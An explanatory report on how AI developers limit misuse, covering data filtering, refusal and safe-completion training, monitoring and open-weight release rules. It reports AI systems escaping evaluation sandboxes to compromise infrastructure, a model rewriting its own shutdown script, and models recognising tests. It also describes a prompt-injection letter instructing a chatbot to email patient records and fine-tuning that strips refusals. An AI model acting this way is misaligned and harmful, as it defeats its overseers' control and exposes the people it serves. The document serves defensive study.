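# Safety, misuse and governance in the development of generative AI models

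## What a model developer can do about misuse

A generative model is an AI model that produces text, images, computer code or other content. Few companies train the most capable ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most organisations that want a chatbot or a coding tool therefore build on a model that someone else trained. The model developer trains the model and decides how to release it, and the application builder builds a product on it. Both can limit the harm people do with the model, but they control different things, and the developer makes its choices first.

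### Misuse and related terms

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Ijitoye, Everitt and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind distinguish it from three other sources of harm: misalignment, where the AI system acts against its developer's intentions; mistakes, where it causes harm that nobody intended; and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people and systems, with no single one at fault. These sources of harm need different remedies. For example, checking a nurse's intentions would not stop a model from mistakenly giving the nurse the wrong dose of a drug.

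Much of the knowledge that worries developers is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A model's knowledge of pathogens helps people develop vaccines but could also help someone modify a dangerous virus. In security, repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding it. A developer that blocks whole topics will therefore cause many false positives, which are harmless requests blocked by a safeguard.

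Libraries and search engines already hold much dangerous information, so developers try to measure uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what existing tools offer. Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable by itself. A developer that uses only its previous model as the baseline could therefore approve every release and end up accepting a total increase in risk that it would have rejected in a single release.

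A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, for instance by rephrasing a request or breaking it into innocent-looking pieces. Jailbreaks vary greatly in severity. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed a system for rating them, modelled on the scores that security teams give to software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system rates jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to deploy.

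### One model, from data to monitoring

A developer first gathers an immense number of training examples, largely from the internet, then removes duplicates and puts the rest into a form the model can learn from. It can also remove dangerous material at this stage. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists the usual tools, including keyword filters and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that label text as allowed or blocked. The Forum advises against relying on filtering alone. Removing everything an attacker might want would ruin the model for much of medicine and security, and a model can also develop a dangerous ability by combining harmless knowledge, such as general chemistry and unrelated optimisation techniques.

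In the next stage, pre-training, the developer runs the data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network, and produces a base model. Changing the choice of data after this point is very expensive, because what the model has learned is spread across its network and is hard to delete. Researchers have tried to remove specific knowledge, which they call unlearning. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) explains that engineers struggle to define exactly what counts as a given capability, to find the data it came from, and to remove it without damaging something else. Many unlearning methods only mask the knowledge, so a developer that regrets its choice of data can either accept masking or pay for another pre-training run.

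A developer also needs to protect a model's weights from the moment they exist. Someone who stole them could remove the model's safeguards and run it unmonitored. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would take years, so a developer has to start on them long before it trains the model that needs them.

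A base model can continue a text but does not consistently help with requests or refuse them. The developer trains it to do both in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, staff write examples of the responses they want, including refusals, and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and the developer trains it to produce answers like the ones they prefer. Adversarial training adds prompts designed to fool the model, so that it learns to resist them. These methods take much less computing power than pre-training but a lot of human labour. The developer can repeat them when a new jailbreak appears.

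Post-training changes how a model behaves but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Anyone who can fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data, can reverse that change with little training. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), existing post-training methods have generally not withstood more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

Developers test a model before releasing it. Many have a safety framework, a set of published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards; twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. In the process the Frontier Model Forum describes, testers first check whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.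 *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) argues that testing capabilities is not enough because, as models approach the thresholds, safety comes to depend on the safeguards. The results of safeguard tests are hard to turn into a decision, since the number of hours hired attackers need to break a safeguard does not translate directly into the probability of a catastrophe.

Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a test that finds no problem is weaker evidence than it looks. Testing can also do damage. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity evaluations that the company ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the models' full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research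 infrastructure, along with systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out protections for research and internal use as well as for release to customers.

A developer's largest irreversible choice is how to release the model. It can host the model, so that customers send requests to its servers and the weights never leave, or it can publish open weights, which anyone may download, run and alter. Open weights have real advantages for researchers and for organisations with little money, and many developers choose them for good reasons. But a developer cannot take the weights back once it has published them. It can release a better version, but people may not adopt it, and copies of the old one stay in circulation. A developer that hosts its model can fix a fault for every user at once. It can also open access to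 a small group first and widen it as the safeguards prove effective.

After release, the developer of a hosted model can monitor how people use it. Automated systems screen individual requests and answers, and staff look for patterns over time, such as a user who keeps probing the same forbidden subject from different angles. An attacker can respond by splitting a project into harmless-looking questions or spreading it over several accounts. Still, the developer can correct problems fastest at this stage, by suspending an account or tightening a classifier the same day. It cannot take back answers that someone has already read or used to train another model. Training a model on another model's answers is known as distillation, and some researchers have passed on strong abilities this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

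### A map of the safeguards

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a report from the research organisation GovAI by Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues (August 2026), divides developers' current practice into five parts: data filtering, post-training, monitoring, access control and pre-deployment evaluation. It covers people outside governments who might use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first two parts act on the model and the next two on its deployment. The report treats pre-deployment evaluation as part of governance, because a test protects nobody until someone acts on the result. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model, under what conditions, and how to design the other four parts. The table maps the five parts to the stages above and shows what happens to each once the weights are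 public.

| Safeguard | When the developer applies it | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before pre-training | Stays in the model, but users can supply the missing knowledge through fine-tuning or in the prompt |
| Post-training | After pre-training, and again as needed | Users can train it away |
| Monitoring | From release onwards | The developer cannot see what happens on downloaded copies |
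| Access control | At release and afterwards | Gone once anyone can download the model |
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Before release and before major updates | Can inform the decision to publish, but cannot reverse it |

Sorting safeguards by who operates them helps companies divide the work. A model-level safeguard is built into the weights through data or training. A system-level safeguard, such as a classifier or an identity check, is run by the developer around a hosted model. An application-level safeguard is added by the application builder for a single product and its users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) uses "system-level" for anything around the model, whoever runs it. That works well enough for a catalogue of techniques, but customers most need to know whether the developer already runs a given safeguard, and the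 broader term doesn't tell them.

The same taxonomy adds a societal level for protections outside AI. For example, companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which works even if a model has no safeguards. The Forum also recorded which techniques its members had committed to by July 2025. Every member's framework mentioned training the model to refuse and automated monitoring of requests and answers, but only some mentioned data filtering.

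None of these safeguards is reliable alone. The November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls all current techniques flawed but finds that layering them can give much stronger protection. How much stronger depends on whether they fail together. If three safeguards each let through one attack in ten, only one in a thousand passes all three when their failures are independent, but one in ten still does when the same attacks defeat all three. A classifier that shares its weaknesses with the model it guards may add little, while an identity check fails for different reasons. The Forum therefore recommends layers whose failures are uncorrelated.

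The developer is responsible for only some of these layers. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might each contribute to an attack. Responsibility for ordinary products is divided in the same way, on a smaller scale.

### Who protects a hospital's chatbot

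A hospital might offer its patients and staff a chatbot that answers questions about appointments and medicines, reads uploaded documents, and looks up records for logged-in patients. If the hospital's software team builds the chatbot on a model hosted by its developer, each question goes to the developer's servers, along with any text the hospital's software adds, and the answer comes back the same way.

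Someone may ask a hospital's chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The model's developer is far better placed than the hospital to prevent a harmful answer. It can train the model to refuse, screen the exchange with a classifier, and employ weapons specialists whom no hospital would have on staff. It also learns from attacks on its other customers. The hospital can easily help by limiting the chatbot to hospital business. It may also have to help with investigations, because the developer might see the hospital's thousands of users as a single customer. If one visitor spends weeks trying to get harmful answers, the hospital may be the only party able to identify them. False positives also matter to the hospital, since its infectious disease doctors have good reasons to ask about pathogens.

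The hospital has better tools than the developer for preventing a wrong dose. It knows the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines. Its software can take doses from an approved list instead of having the model generate them, and a pharmacist can check the result. Only the hospital can test the chatbot with its own records and procedures. The developer can lower the model's general error rate and be candid about where it performs badly. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing techniques reduce failures, but not enough for many high-stakes settings, so the hospital would still need to check the output even if it switched to a better model.

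Preventing leaks of patient records is also mainly the hospital's responsibility, because the model cannot reveal a record it never received. If the software fetches only the logged-in patient's file, no jailbreak will expose another patient's. A clever prompt may be enough to expose other files if the software gives the model the whole database and relies on instructions to keep them private. The developer still has some responsibility, because requests containing medical details pass through its servers. It must secure any copies it keeps and limit how long it keeps them. That limit conflicts somewhat with misuse monitoring, which works better with a longer history, so the two organisations have to settle the matter in their contract.

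Malicious documents most clearly require safeguards from both the developer and the hospital. A patient uploads a referral letter in which an attacker has hidden an instruction, perhaps telling the chatbot to email the patient's file to an outside address. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Unlike in an ordinary jailbreak, the user may be innocent, so checking the user's identity does not help. The developer can train the model to treat text inside a document as information and not as instructions. That training will sometimes fail, and the damage then depends on what the hospital has allowed the chatbot to do. A chatbot without email access, for example, cannot email the file even if it tries to follow the hidden instruction.

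A thief who steals a nurse's password at a hospital can see whatever the nurse could see, and the hospital can make this harder by requiring a second proof of identity at login. A thief who steals the hospital's own access key can send requests to the model developer in the hospital's name. The hospital has to keep that key secret, but the developer may be the first to notice that a customer who normally asks about appointments has started asking for malicious code, and it can cut the key off. The theft is more dangerous if the developer has vetted the hospital's laboratory and given it a model with fewer restrictions on biology, because the thief can then use that model too. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, hosting services, organisations that offer AI applications and users each to secure the systems they control. Under that proposal, both the hospital and the developer would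 have duties to prevent misuse of the key.

The division of responsibility would shift if the hospital downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own machines. The hospital would benefit because patients' questions would no longer need to leave the building. But as the host, it would have to run its own classifiers, watch for abuse and install every update itself. It would also inherit any flaws in the model. The developer's only remaining protection against the visitor asking about pathogens would be what it had built into the weights before publishing them.

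## Filtering training data for models whose weights are published

Classifiers, identity checks and monitoring only work while requests pass through the developer's servers. People who download a model's weights can run it without these safeguards, even if the developer also publishes its classifier. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but a little fine-tuning removes them and makes the underlying knowledge accessible again.

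Removing dangerous text before pre-training might give longer-lasting protection, because the model never learns the material. An attacker has to teach it the subject, which takes suitable text, computing time and some skill. Filtering cannot prevent this, so researchers judge filtering by how much extra training it takes to restore the missing ability. They measure that training in tokens (words or pieces of words) or in steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of text.

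### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

By August 2025 several leading developers had said that they filtered hazardous material out of their training data, but none had explained exactly what they removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at the AI research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gave those details for models its researchers trained from scratch.

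The team used WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It is a public set of multiple-choice questions written by subject experts on topics close to biological weapons, such as dual-use virology. The questions are fairly harmless, but a model that knows nothing about these topics would probably be little help to someone building a weapon.

Filtering had two steps. First, a language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the topics in question, and a simple program searched every training document for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pre-training documents, stayed in. This step used almost no computing power. In the second step, a small classifier judged the flagged documents by their meaning, so that it could keep, for instance, a school biology text that mentions pathogens. The team had trained this classifier on about 198,000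 labelled documents. Running it took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which was small even then, and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a separate phase with more specialised and instructive text. One model trained on all the data. For the "strong filter" model, the team discarded every document that the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the last one. For the "weak filter" model, the team filtered the main phase in the same way but used the classifier in the last phase, where it removed only 4.96%. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the documents flagged in that phase, which suggests how much harmless science a word list removes on its own. The team repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so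 that every model trained on the same amount.

For comparison, the team also protected copies of the unfiltered model with two post-training methods. The first, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity. The second combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the model's internal activity during training so that it learns to behave well despite the disturbance.

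Scores on the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, when random guessing should give 25%. The researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second test of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test. On the multiple-choice test they scored well below the unfiltered model, although circuit breaking lowered scores a little further. Filtering caused no visible loss on 53 non-biology subjects in a broad exam benchmark, or on tests of common sense and reading. Before any tampering, filtering therefore worked about as well as developers' existing methods.

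Filtering did much better once the team began to attack the models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the word list, which were close to ideal material for an attacker. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood. Circuit breaking also weakened quickly after harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles, while the filtered models gained none of the filtered knowledge.

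The attack ended at 10,000 steps, so the result does not show what a longer attack would achieve. The researchers did not consider this a large number of steps. All of their fine-tuning attacks together took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run several thousand. They had more hope that attackers would struggle to find good text. Making the WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly hazardous documents might be harder to assemble. They acknowledged that nobody knows how the effort of assembling such a collection relates to the damage it could do.

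### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that appears in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtered models on 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, asking each question once on its own and once with the abstract in the prompt. The models performed well when they had the abstract. This is hard to avoid because the filter is meant to leave general reading and reasoning intact, and a model needs those abilities to use a document it is given. A search tool could supply the documents automatically.

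The researchers argued that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person can find it too, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a model that reads twenty papers, explains how they fit together and answers questions about what went wrong in the laboratory.

Circuit breaking helped here because it made the model worse at using the passage. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection across the team's attacks, but every combination failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The same weakness could be useful on a hosted model. A developer could train the model without the dual-use material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the model to it only for vetted customers.

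Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing unwanted behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that precise scientific knowledge may come from a small share of documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes can develop from almost any text. The paper also reports an attempt to go further by adding false biology documents to the training data. This had no convincing benefit, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores.

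### Filtering single tokens, and other refinements

Discarding a whole document because of one problematic sentence wastes the rest of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Using medicine as a stand-in for harmful knowledge, they tried to keep a model from learning it while preserving the model's knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. They labelled a sample of text with a tool that breaks another model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as references to health, then trained a small classifier to label the rest. One version of the method kept the medical tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them, and the other replaced them with a placeholder.

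The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters. Replacing medical tokens in its training data made it as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computing power. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger ones.

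Filtering by token also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model with tokens replaced refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it still answered ordinary questions. The model with whole documents removed refused medical and ordinary questions at similar rates.

The factor of 7,000 describes how far behind the model is before anyone tampers with it, not how durable the filtering is. Fine-tuning closes that gap with far less training than the factor suggests. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this on models of up to about a billion parameters, again with medicine as the forbidden subject. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. This took about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, after document filtering and 230,000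 after token filtering. It took 150,000 when unlearning was applied to a filtered model after pre-training.

Glarou and Jaggi then trained with the discarded documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical text, which made the model worse at predicting it. Restoring this model took 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as restoring a model trained with filtering alone. The advantage grew quickly with model size, from only threefold in their smallest model. The method harmed performance on biology slightly more than document filtering did, but less than token filtering did at that size.

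The two teams that reported figures of 100,000 and 300 million tokens for the same basic safeguard measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict medical text as well as its unfiltered counterpart, and a model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers well before it learns many facts. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions. In the *DETER* experiments, the model with active suppression still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one at the end of the longest attack, though by then it had lost its lead over token filtering. A developer should be wary of quoting either number as the strength of its own filter.

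*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative to filtering that directs what the model learns about a dangerous subject into a reserved set of parameters, which the developer can delete before release. In a test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method struck a better balance between what the model lost and what it kept than either a narrow or a broad filter. The developer could also keep the full version for vetted users, getting two models from a single pre-training run.

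### Restoring what a filter removed

The most discouraging evidence comes from protein language models, which are trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use them to predict, among other things, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and data filtering has been their preferred safeguard. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data from which they had removed viral proteins.

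Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, and hardly changed their performance on other proteins. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed sequences, which almost entirely restored their performance on viral proteins. This cost no more than about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model.

The effect also varied between virus families, which the averages did not show. Retroviruses accounted for most of the largest model's decline in performance. They were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the model had become worse at predicting the effects of mutations, and it was barely worse for the family that includes influenza. A developer who checked only the average score for viruses could wrongly believe that the filter had covered the viruses of greatest concern.

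Maiwald and colleagues also recalculated the cost of undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* and put it at less than $100, and nearer $50 for a single run, if the attacker already has a suitable dataset. They dispute how much the earlier result is worth, but their work is not a failed replication, because they did not repeat the language-model experiment and their own filters also caused a selective loss. Some of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in the earlier work.

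Filtering helps most when the removed knowledge is scarce and scattered, because an attacker needs a dataset to restore it. It helps least with knowledge that researchers have already catalogued, such as viral sequences, which are sorted in databases and ready for training. There may be no such collection of the practical know-how that a language model would need, in which case the attacker has to find experts or become one. Even then, only one person has to succeed, because they can publish the restored model for everyone else to download.

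### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and ask how bad the result would be. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Before then, developers had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argued that this tests the wrong model, since a determined attacker will alter the released one. People had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

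The OpenAI team therefore fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as it could make it, a method it called malicious fine-tuning. It assumed an attacker who had good engineers, data in the right field and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. The team first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general ability. The team then tried to make one copy better at biology, by training it with access to a web browser, and another better at hacking, by training it on security competitions. OpenAI did not release the altered weights.

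OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, one of its own hosted models, and of three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Training improved the biology scores considerably, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The altered model still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The altered model was generally the most capable of the open models, but on most tests at least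 one existing open model came close to the unaltered gpt-oss.

Cybersecurity training achieved very little. The altered model still performed worse than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training could not improve results by removing refusals. Most of its failures came from poor planning, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early. A developer could not rely on these results for a later model with better general skills.

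OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The team gave extra training to its own model but not to the other open models in the comparison, which would tend to exaggerate gpt-oss's lead and so the risk of releasing it. However, the training sets were small and the tools simple, so a real attacker might do better. OpenAI also designed the test, ran most of it and made the decision to publish.

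The same study suggests that removing only part of the relevant data may have little effect. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and had also cut several biology datasets by about half. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and had not had its biology data halved, so the halving had no substantial effect. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, removed nearly everything its word list could find. The results probably differ because scientific texts repeat one another, so half of them still contain most of the facts. OpenAI listed training gpt-oss on the filtered-out documents as one way an attacker might get more from the model, but did not test it.

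### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss is an example of the marginal-risk argument. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. If people can already download an equally capable open model, withholding another one prevents little harm and denies the public any good it would have done.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that publishing weights allows more open research and testing. For example, the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* are public, so anyone can study what the missing data changed. Organisations can also keep confidential data on their own machines, as the hospital could. But Casper and colleagues find little research on safety tools made for open-weight models, and they list 16 unsolved technical problems, from training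 data to tracking what happens to models after release. They want developers to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights.

Each new open model raises the baseline against which the next is compared, so the small increases that Bengio and colleagues warned of can compound here too, even across competing developers. Wallace and colleagues raised this objection to their own argument and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. In practice, that means setting a capability level above which a developer will not publish a model's weights, whatever its competitors have done.

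Safeguards also complicate comparisons between open and hosted models. A criminal using o3 has to get past refusals and avoid account suspension, while one running gpt-oss on a private machine does not. OpenAI dealt with this by comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse biology requests, as a rough upper limit on what jailbreaks could extract from the hosted version. That comparison is fair if hosted safeguards are easy to defeat, but if they work well, an open model that scores a little below o3 could still be more useful to a criminal. Better safeguards on hosted models therefore raise the marginal risk of publishing weights, even when the open model stays the same.

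The argument works best for a single release of a model that is clearly less capable than those already public. It is much weaker as a basis for a permanent policy, or for a developer whose model would be the most capable available.

### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind one of the models in OpenAI's comparison, turned these comparisons into release rules. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its risk management policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek says it will continue to publish weights. But it now requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing it, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so a model approved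 for hosting may not be approved for publication.

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that DeepSeek tests each model without guardrails before publishing it, because the guardrails on its servers do not come with the weights. Concordia AI, which DeepSeek had hired to assess one of its models, had found in November 2026 that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. That test concerns loss of control rather than misuse, but a downloaded copy would lack the guardrails' protection against both.

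DeepSeek assigns each model to one of three tiers in each area of risk. 程 (2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, written for the technology outlet Zhidx.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model in DeepSeek's comparison set | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
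| L2 | At or above that model, but below leading hosted models | DeepSeek analyses how close the remaining risk comes to its red lines, tests the model without guardrails, applies strict safeguards and considers a staged release; its ethics committee must approve |
| L3 | At or above leading hosted models | DeepSeek does not publish unless its analysis shows a safety margin below the red line, which it records internally; its ethics committee must approve |

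For L2 models, DeepSeek gives priority to safeguards that still work after release, and data filtering is one of the few that can. 程 reports that DeepSeek checks its data sources and filters its pre-training text, but does not say what it removes or how much. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The experiments on unlearning suggest that it would be difficult to durably remove a capability from a finished model.

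The L1 rule is the simplest form of the marginal-risk argument and has the same weakness. If a competitor publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model in L2 can drop to L1 without changing. The L3 boundary likewise rises as hosted models improve. DeepSeek does require its assessors to record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of a release to each risk, which could reveal a gradual build-up, but the published accounts do not give a cumulative total that would stop a release.

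Outsiders will be able to check some of this. DeepSeek promises a model card with each release that summarises the test results and its reasons for publishing, and once the weights are published, anyone can repeat the tests without guardrails. 程 asks how DeepSeek will quantify the safety margin for an L3 model, which outsiders will not be able to check because the record stays inside the company. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and from teams that include safety, legal and product, and it can invite outside experts when it sees a need. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep such voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. An L3 release would be a hard test of DeepSeek's commitments, since the model would be as capable as the best hosted systems and DeepSeek could not withdraw it.

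## Training a model to answer safely instead of refusing: OpenAI's safe completions

A useful model keeps most dual-use knowledge even after filtering, so its developer relies on post-training to determine how it responds to requests for that knowledge. For years, developers mainly trained models to refuse dangerous requests. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI switched to a method it calls safe completions, which trains the model to help as much as the company's safety policy allows, even when that is less than the user wanted.

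### How developers trained models to refuse

Refusal training usually began with supervised fine-tuning on example refusals. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a grader scored the model's answers and training made high-scoring ones more likely. The grader was usually a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers, though some developers replaced many of these human judgements with judgements from an AI system. OpenAI also tried rule-based rewards, which divide a written policy into clauses and score an answer against each one.

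OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI trained them to reason about the safety policy during that stage, using a method called deliberative alignment.

The outcome was still a yes-or-no decision based on the request. Under OpenAI's old policy on wrongdoing, the model refused any request for advice or instructions, and any prompt that came too close to one. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) consider this appropriate for early models such as the original GPT-4, but think it fails to use newer models' ability to make finer distinctions.

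### Two versions of a question about fireworks

The OpenAI team illustrates the problem with a question about igniting a small amount of pyrotechnic material from 25 metres away. The question asks for the electrical specifications of the firing circuit and the probability of a misfire. When the team worded it as a dry technical exercise, o3 answered in full and listed components. The team then reworded the question to open by asking how to light the material at a distance, and o3 refused to help at all, even though the information requested was exactly the same. In its written reasoning, o3 had treated the first version as a design calculation and the second as instructions for an explosive device.

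A display technician or a bomb-maker could have sent either version of the prompt. The full answer could help the bomb-maker, while the refusal is useless to someone trying to fix a fireworks display, as in OpenAI's example. Training the model to recognise bad intent better would not have solved this problem, because neither prompt reveals who is asking.

*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) traces jailbreaks and false positives to the same fault, which is that models attend to a request's wording rather than its outcome. It classifies each request by whether the wording sounds risky and whether fulfilling it would cause real harm. Models do well when the two agree. When they differ, a model that attends to wording answers harmful requests that sound innocent, which is a jailbreak, and refuses harmless requests that sound alarming, which is a false positive. Making such a model more cautious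 would reduce jailbreaks but increase false positives.

Dual-use questions complicate even this scheme, because the harm depends on how much detail the answer contains. An explanation of why firing circuits need a safety margin is harmless, but a parts list may not be. With safe completions, OpenAI tries to train the model to choose the right level of detail.

### The new policy and the training examples

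OpenAI first rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to focus on the effect of the response rather than the user's apparent intent. Under the new policy, a model may not make a harmful act substantially easier, for example by giving a procedure, solving a technical problem, disclosing sensitive data or suggesting ideas. It may therefore describe in general terms how car thieves work, but may not give instructions that someone could follow. If a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model still politely refuses, even if it would answer the same question for anyone else.

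The team then made example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, which has a written specification of what is safe. The team attached the specification to the prompt, told a reasoning model to consult it, and recorded the model's reasoning and answer. Another model, also given the specification, checked the answers so that the team could discard unsafe ones. The team then trained the new model on the original prompts, without the specification, paired with the recorded reasoning and answers, so that it learned to apply the specification without being shown it.

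The model learns three kinds of response from the examples. It answers harmless questions in full. When the policy restricts a subject without forbidding it, the model gives general guidance and leaves out anything a person could act on directly. When it cannot safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and offers an alternative. In one example, a user asks about paying for chewing gum and walking out with earbuds hidden in a bag. The model declines to advise on theft, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

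### Scoring three answers by hand

The main change is in the reinforcement learning stage. Two graders read the prompt and the model's final answer, and each gives a score between 0 and 1. The safety grader gives 1 to an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 to a serious or definite violation, and something in between to a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness grader gives a high score for either of two things: doing what the user asked, or serving the user's underlying goals with good alternatives and a well-explained refusal. Multiplying the two scores gives the reward:

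r = h × s

Here r is the reward, h is helpfulness and s is safety. The table applies the formula to three answers to the fireworks question. The scores are invented for illustration, but the third answer is close to the one GPT-5 gave.

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications and a parts list | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
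| No figures, but directions to the safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and an offer of a circuit model without numbers | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

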